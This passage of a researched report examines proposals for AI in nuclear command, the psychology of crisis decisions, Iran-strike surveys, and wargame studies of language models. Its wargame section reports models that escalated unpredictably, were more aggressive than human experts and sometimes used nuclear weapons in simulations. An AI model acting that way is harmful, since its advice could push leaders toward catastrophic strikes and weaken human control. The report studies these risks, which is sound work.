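Critics also disagree with some of the entries. Lin rates planning as low-stakes and gives it five points, partly because people can review plans made in peacetime. Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, argues in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that AI should not select targets for nuclear war plans at all. Kimball fears that faster work will weaken oversight of the plans as well as the decisions. A flawed plan does no harm while it is unused, but in a crisis a president might choose from it within minutes.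 Planning is therefore low-stakes only if the peacetime review is thorough.

The criteria measure risk but not benefit, so they cannot show whether AI would improve on current practice. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* raises this objection for decision-making, the function with Lin's lowest score. A president with minutes to respond cannot weigh the options carefully today, and software that estimated the military effects and civilian harm of each might help. This argument is reasonable for estimates that experts have tested beforehand, but much weaker for software that recommends an option, because the president would have no time to find out the reasons for the recommendation.

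### The uses Lin favours

Lin is most comfortable with AI in force management. Predictive maintenance meets all six criteria, and Lin also sees a role for AI in deciding who may work near nuclear weapons. The US Personnel Reliability Program continuously evaluates people with nuclear duties on matters such as finances, conduct, mental health and alcohol use. This produces more information than staff can easily read, so AI could flag items for them to examine.

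Such a system would need careful reviewers. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 people in a workforce of 10,000 pose a real danger. Software that caught nine of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would produce about 109 flags, about 100 of them mistaken. Reviewers might get used to dismissing flags, and the dangerous person the software missed could escape attention.

AI could also control physical access to nuclear weapons by checking whether a person's walk or other behaviour matches patterns on file. Lin argues that this would strengthen human control over the weapons, because only approved people could reach them. But a mistake that admitted the wrong person would not be low-stakes, which casts doubt on the perfect score for force management. Guards would need to keep checking identities by other means.

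Lin expects AI to bring incremental improvements at the laboratories that maintain the weapons, but probably no fundamentally new kinds of weapon. The largest gains may come from combining large amounts of varied information for force management and situation monitoring, which Lin calls transformational. AI may therefore be especially useful for situation monitoring, even though Lin's criteria give a mixed result for that use.

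### Lin's premises about machine learning

Lin bases this caution partly on three claims about machine learning: people cannot understand how advanced systems reach their conclusions, the systems offer only statistical explanations, and they reorganise existing knowledge without creating anything new. Research in 2026 supports the first claim better than the other two.

Researchers have made some progress in understanding how these systems work internally. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was monitoring models with tools that translate their internal activity into text. Fully explaining how a model worked had proved difficult, however, and Lindsey's team did not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A nuclear commander who needs to know why a system reported an attack would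 therefore have good reason to distrust an explanation from such tools.

Two results in mathematics have since weakened the claim about new knowledge. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Two months later, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao discussed an example found with AI that refuted a long-standing conjecture in algebra, and noted that it was very quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The slides distinguish insight into known facts from new facts, so Lin could reply that such results only draw out what was already implicit in known mathematics. But that standard would also mean that human mathematicians do not create new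 knowledge.

These results also weaken the claim that machine learning can offer only statistical explanations. Training is statistical, but a trained system can produce a proof, which gives reasons that people can check without understanding the system. Shanahan, the retired general who wrote the Arms Control Association's 2025 critique, includes deductive reasoning among the human abilities that machines cannot replicate, and the results count against that claim too.

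Lin's criteria still apply without these premises. Mathematics fits the requirement of a checkable answer unusually well, because a proof can be tested line by line and nobody has to act on it before the checking is done. Leaders who receive an attack warning have neither advantage. However, as AI becomes more capable, governments could be tempted to use it in areas where its successes elsewhere are a poor guide to how it will perform.

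### Making human control workable

It is hard to tell how urgent the problem is. In September 2025 Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, saw no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 or formal NC2 procedures. In June 2026 Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity continued. Kimball quotes the head of Strategic Command telling Congress in March that AI was "now integral" to its mission. This is compatible with the other statements because the commander was describing the analysis of large data streams, which does not necessarily put AI inside the launch system.

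Shanahan worries most about that sort of indirect use. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many systems not classed as nuclear pass information to them. A language model might summarise intelligence for a conventional operation, and its summary might then shape advice to the president without anyone knowing that AI had helped write it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and to map where AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions. Judging AI function by function can miss this risk, because several uses could each look safe while an error passed from one to the next. Lin acknowledges that failures elsewhere can reach NC2, but the table does not account for them.

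Scharre and Depp call the 2024 agreement between China and the United States a valuable first step but say much work remains. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in the Arms Control Association's magazine, argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Kimball suggests some possible safeguards, such as keeping warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority and having nuclear-armed states report regularly to an international group of experts on their use of AI. Disconnecting the algorithms would prevent a machine from launching by itself, but a leader could still receive a single confident and mistaken recommendation.

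The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* addresses that danger more directly. Its minimum conditions are that leaders know which assessments come from AI, can challenge the assumptions and confidence levels behind them, and keep their authority. Labeling the AI assessments could satisfy the first condition. But challenging an assessment takes time, and a president might have too little under launch on warning, whatever the rules required. Kimball's proposal to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation may therefore do more to preserve human control than another rule about software.

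In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, proposes regular, independent reviews of nuclear and related systems to look for ways that AI could contribute to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The reviews could also help with a problem Lin identifies, which is that policymakers should make many of the decisions about nuclear AI, but the managers of individual programmes are more likely to introduce it. A manager applying Lin's criteria to one upgrade may not know what other programmes have added, whereas an independent team with access to all of them could look for errors that might spread between systems.

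## How people and language models judge in a crisis

Keeping a person in charge of nuclear weapons helps only if that person judges well. Lin has examined this problem with Paul Slovic, an outside collaborator and professor of psychology at the University of Oregon (NSI, *Putin and the Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, 2023). In their 2020 book chapter, *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, Slovic and Lin argue that the mental habits that serve people well in daily life serve them badly in decisions about nuclear war.

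### Psychic numbing and the prominence effect

The chapter relies on the common distinction between fast thinking, which uses intuition and gut feeling, and slow thinking, which uses deliberate analysis, often with numbers. Fast thinking fails in catastrophes because feelings don't add or multiply. Slow thinking can also fail, when attitudes that people don't know they hold lead them to a careful decision that violates their own values.

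Psychic numbing is a failure of fast thinking in which people feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. If every civilian life has equal value, a strike that kills 2 million people is 20 times worse than one that kills 100,000. But Slovic's research suggests that concern rises steeply with the first life at risk and then levels off. For example, if concern grew with the square root of the number of deaths, the larger strike would feel only about four and a half times worse. Sometimes total concern even falls as the number of victims rises, which the chapter calls compassion collapse.

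Slovic and Lin find signs of numbing in military history. Between 1955 and 1961, the expected death toll of the American nuclear war plan rose from about 15 million to more than 200 million. Daniel Ellsberg, a former military analyst, wrote that nobody had made a new judgement that the increase was necessary. Planners had assumed that hydrogen bombs would replace atomic bombs against much the same targets. The case of General Curtis LeMay, who directed the firebombing of Japanese cities, is less clear. He said after the war that killing Japanese people hadn't bothered him and that his concern had been to end the war. He may have been numb, or he may have thought about the deaths and decided that victory justified them.

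The remark also fits the prominence effect, in which people decide by the value that is easiest to defend and neglect the others. Leaders find it hard to trade national security against the lives of enemy civilians, so they tend to decide on security alone. A leader who sincerely cares about foreign civilians could therefore approve an attack without weighing their deaths. Rose McDermott, a political scientist at Brown University, discusses the prominence effect in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, along with overconfidence, the planning fallacy (underestimating what a plan will take) and the illusion of validity (trusting a judgement more than the evidence warrants). McDermott argues that emerging technologies may worsen all four.

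In 2020, Slovic and Lin worried about social media, which delivers short, vivid messages that invite quick reactions. Both leaders and the crews who would carry out a launch order read these messages. Russell Dougherty, a former head of Strategic Air Command, had warned that it might be critical to keep those crews from hearing any debate about using nuclear weapons. Shielding them from it is hard to imagine now that they carry phones. An adversary might try to spread doubt among the crews, hoping that some would not carry out an order.

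The chapter mainly recommends giving leaders more time to decide, which a country could do by arranging its forces so that it never needed to launch on warning. Slovic and Lin also suggest requiring a second official to agree to any launch, and having a senior adviser confront the president with the likely human consequences. They want the real decision-makers to rehearse, as the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff did in Proud Prophet, a 1983 exercise that ended in simulated global nuclear war. The Reagan administration's nuclear rhetoric became less aggressive afterwards, but the timing alone does not prove that the exercise was the cause.

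### Surveys about a nuclear strike on Iran

The chapter also cites *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), by Scott Sagan of CISAC and Benjamin Valentino, a political scientist at Dartmouth College. Their survey gave Americans a choice like the one Harry Truman faced in 1945. In the scenario, the United States is fighting a ground war against Iran. It can keep fighting and win, losing about 20,000 more troops, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. Some respondents read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million.

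About 56 per cent preferred the smaller strike to the ground war, and about 48 per cent preferred the larger strike. Almost 60 per cent in each group said they would approve if the government had already chosen the strike. CISAC presented the survey as evidence against a "nuclear taboo", a deeply held moral rule against using nuclear weapons. Slovic and Lin conclude that public opinion would probably not restrain a president. Approval is the right measure for that conclusion, but it overstates how many people would choose such a strike themselves.

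In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) varied the death tolls in the same scenario. They surveyed 2,957 American adults in autumn 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Expected American deaths in the ground war ranged from 100 to 40,000 across versions, and one version did not mention American deaths. Each respondent first chose between the ground war and one nuclear strike, which would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians. Later, everyone chose again with both strikes available.

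| Strike offered first | Chose it over the ground war | Chose the 100,000-death strike when offered both | Chose the 2-million-death strike when offered both | Total for either strike when offered both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 28.2% | 4.0% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 34.9% | 5.1% | 40.0% |

In the first round, a death toll 20 times higher reduced average support by only four percentage points. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to psychic numbing, but that can't be the whole explanation, because about 70 per cent of respondents chose the ground war, and anyone who rejects nuclear weapons on principle will give the same answer whatever the death toll. The drop was also larger when 40,000 American lives were at stake, with 50 per cent supporting the smaller strike and 35.9 per cent the larger. Many people therefore did respond to the number of Iranian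 deaths once the American losses were large.

Another part of the survey tests numbing more directly. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* reports less support for a strike that cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than for one that cut them from 8,000 to none, though both would save 8,000 troops. Numbing would explain the difference, since 8,000 lives seem to matter less within a larger loss, but some respondents may have wanted to avoid any American deaths at all.

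The strike people saw first affected their choices in the second round. Among those who had first seen only the strike that would kill 2 million people, 169 switched from the ground war to the smaller strike when it became available. One called it "kind of like a bargain". In the group that had started with the smaller strike, only 39 people switched from the ground war to that strike after seeing the larger one.

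The researchers also scored respondents on eight punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Those who held five or more were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who held one or none. Among the most punitive respondents, more than 40 per cent would have used a nuclear weapon to save 100 American soldiers. Republicans supported the strikes about twice as often as Democrats, but most of that gap disappeared when the researchers compared people with similar punitive attitudes.

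Members of the public answering a survey have no advisers and no responsibility for the outcome, so these percentages don't show what a president would do. But they do weaken the assumption that a person who knows the casualty figures will weigh them properly.

### What AI could add

Slovic and Lin (2026) apply this research to AI in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in October. They argue that AI could help cause a nuclear war without launching a weapon, recommending a strike or intending harm. It could do so by giving leaders false or misleading reports, or more information than they can digest. As an example of false output, they link to a CNN report on the Chinese ship that US forces prepared to board. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, also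 complains that imaginary doomsday scenarios distract the technology industry from a real scare between nuclear powers.

Slovic and Lin add that accurate information can be dangerous too. Better sensors and more reliable software would not solve that problem. In their hypothetical military exercise, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official interprets the movement as a possible sign of preparations. The survey supports the broader point, because many respondents chose the strike even after receiving explicit casualty estimates.

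However, Slovic and Lin overstate one result. They write that support for some nuclear option rose to 40 per cent when people could compare the two strikes, even though many participants had earlier rejected the smaller one. The rise occurred only among people who were first offered the larger strike alone, so they couldn't have rejected the smaller one earlier.

The survey did not involve AI or simulate the time pressure of an attack, so the claim that AI makes these biases worse is an inference. It is plausible where software helps draw up the options. A program that added an extreme strike to the list might change little for a president already considering a limited one. But a program that offered a smaller strike after the president refused a large one could make nuclear use more likely, even if all its estimates were correct. Human advisers can do the same, deliberately or not.

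Software might also help. Support for the larger strike fell from 27.6 to 5.1 per cent when people saw both strikes together, and Slovic and colleagues recommend decision-support systems designed around the limits of human judgement. Such a system could show long-term consequences, like famine, beside the immediate military gains. No one knows whether this would work as intended on a frightened leader.

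Even sceptics about AI risk accept much of this argument. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon. Slovic and Lin also expect a human to make the fatal mistake, and disagree with the article mainly about how much AI could contribute to it.

### Language models in wargames

Two experiments in 2024 tested what language models tend to advise in a crisis. Jacquelyn Schneider, the CISAC affiliate who runs Hoover's wargaming initiative, worked on both.

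In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran simulations in which a single language model directed eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. The model could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peaceful diplomacy to a nuclear attack. The simulations began in peace, with an invasion or with a cyberattack. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a base version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to respond safely and helpfully.

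All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even when the simulation began in peace. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The base version of GPT-4, which lacked the further training that products on sale have had, was the most erratic and violent. Its behavior is weak evidence about those products, but it suggests that the other models' restraint came partly from that training.

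The second experiment, reported in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared language models with people. It has a closer link to CISAC because Harold Trinkunas, the centre's deputy director, co-wrote the paper. The researchers had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between China and the United States. They then asked OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations to simulate teams of players in the same crisis.

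The models' choices broadly matched the experts' in strategy but differed significantly in individual actions, and could be more aggressive. The simulated players also argued with one another much less than real advisers do. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. In the Iran survey, by contrast, people's punitive attitudes strongly predicted their choices. A government that used these models to rehearse a crisis with a particular foreign leader could therefore learn very little about that leader.

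In a study published in 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. Payne's games began with a confrontation between two nuclear powers, while the earlier models each ran eight countries that sometimes started at peace, so the result doesn't show that models have become more warlike since 2024.

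Payne's rules also affected how the games ended. With a small probability, the game replaced a player's chosen action with a more escalatory one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act, and only the affected player knew it was an accident. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that these accidents could only escalate the conflict and occurred only once a game had reached the nuclear threshold. It attributes twice as many of the full-scale nuclear wars to accidents as to the models' decisions. The objection applies to those final outcomes, but it doesn't explain why the models so often reached the nuclear threshold.

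A broader objection is that simulated play does not predict what states would do. A model faces no real consequences when its simulated country is destroyed. Players in human wargames don't either, though the problem is milder there. A model may also have learned from novels and strategy books that fictional crises usually escalate, and no government has proposed letting one conduct a war alone.

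These experiments are weak forecasts of war, but they are better evidence about whether a model's advice is dependable. An officer who asks a model for possible courses of action needs to know whether a small change in the question would change the answer, and *Human vs. Machine* found that the models' responses depended on the simulation's setup. Anyone considering a current model would have to repeat the test, because results from 2024 may no longer apply.

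### Automation bias and the honors theses

Even a dependable model could do harm if people trusted it too much. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, but the bias levelled off among people who knew the most. Brief training could therefore make a watch officer more likely to trust AI too much. However, the participants were members of the public, and their mistakes put no lives at risk.

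Alexander Chasun, a Stanford student in the 2026–27 class of CISAC's undergraduate honors programme, plans to run a controlled experiment on weapons targeting. It would test whether human review catches an AI's false targets or whether automation bias undermines that review. There are no results yet. The experiment is for a final-year thesis tentatively titled as a study of psychological bias and meaningful human control when AI helps to choose targets. Colin Kahl and Abby Fanlo are the advisers.

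Two students in the 2024–25 class chose related subjects. Michael Murray, advised by David Cohen and Lin, proposed to assess AI in American bombing operations. Murray's starting point was that the armed forces collect more intelligence than they can process and are developing AI to recommend targets from it. Emma Barrosa, advised by Schneider and Fearon, proposed to study how a wargame's design affects its players' decisions, a subject that Barrosa said few researchers had explored. The answer would also matter for the experiments with language models, because the quality of any comparison between people and models depends on the design of the game they both play. Barrosa also spoke on a wargaming panel in March 2025, according to the Hoover Institution's *Women of Wargaming* (2025).

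CISAC announced both theses under tentative titles, which are a poor guide to what students end up writing. All eight members of the following class changed their titles before they finished, and several switched to new subjects. Aylin Salahifar, for example, planned to write about Syria after the fall of Bashar al-Assad but wrote her thesis on how generative AI is changing the operations of malicious non-state groups.

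Other completed theses cover AI and security more broadly. In 2024 Kyla Guru wrote about using language models to identify the state behind a cyberattack, and Marianne Lu compared American and Chinese perceptions of competition over AI, according to CISAC. Taeil Matthew Kim's 2026 thesis simulated five pathogens to compare ways of using AI against disease outbreaks. In the simulations, only a combination of AI for individual patients and AI for the whole health system had a meaningful effect against the fastest-developing diseases. None of the theses that CISAC lists as completed in 2024 or 2026, and none of the projects it announced for 2024–25, is about AI in nuclear command.
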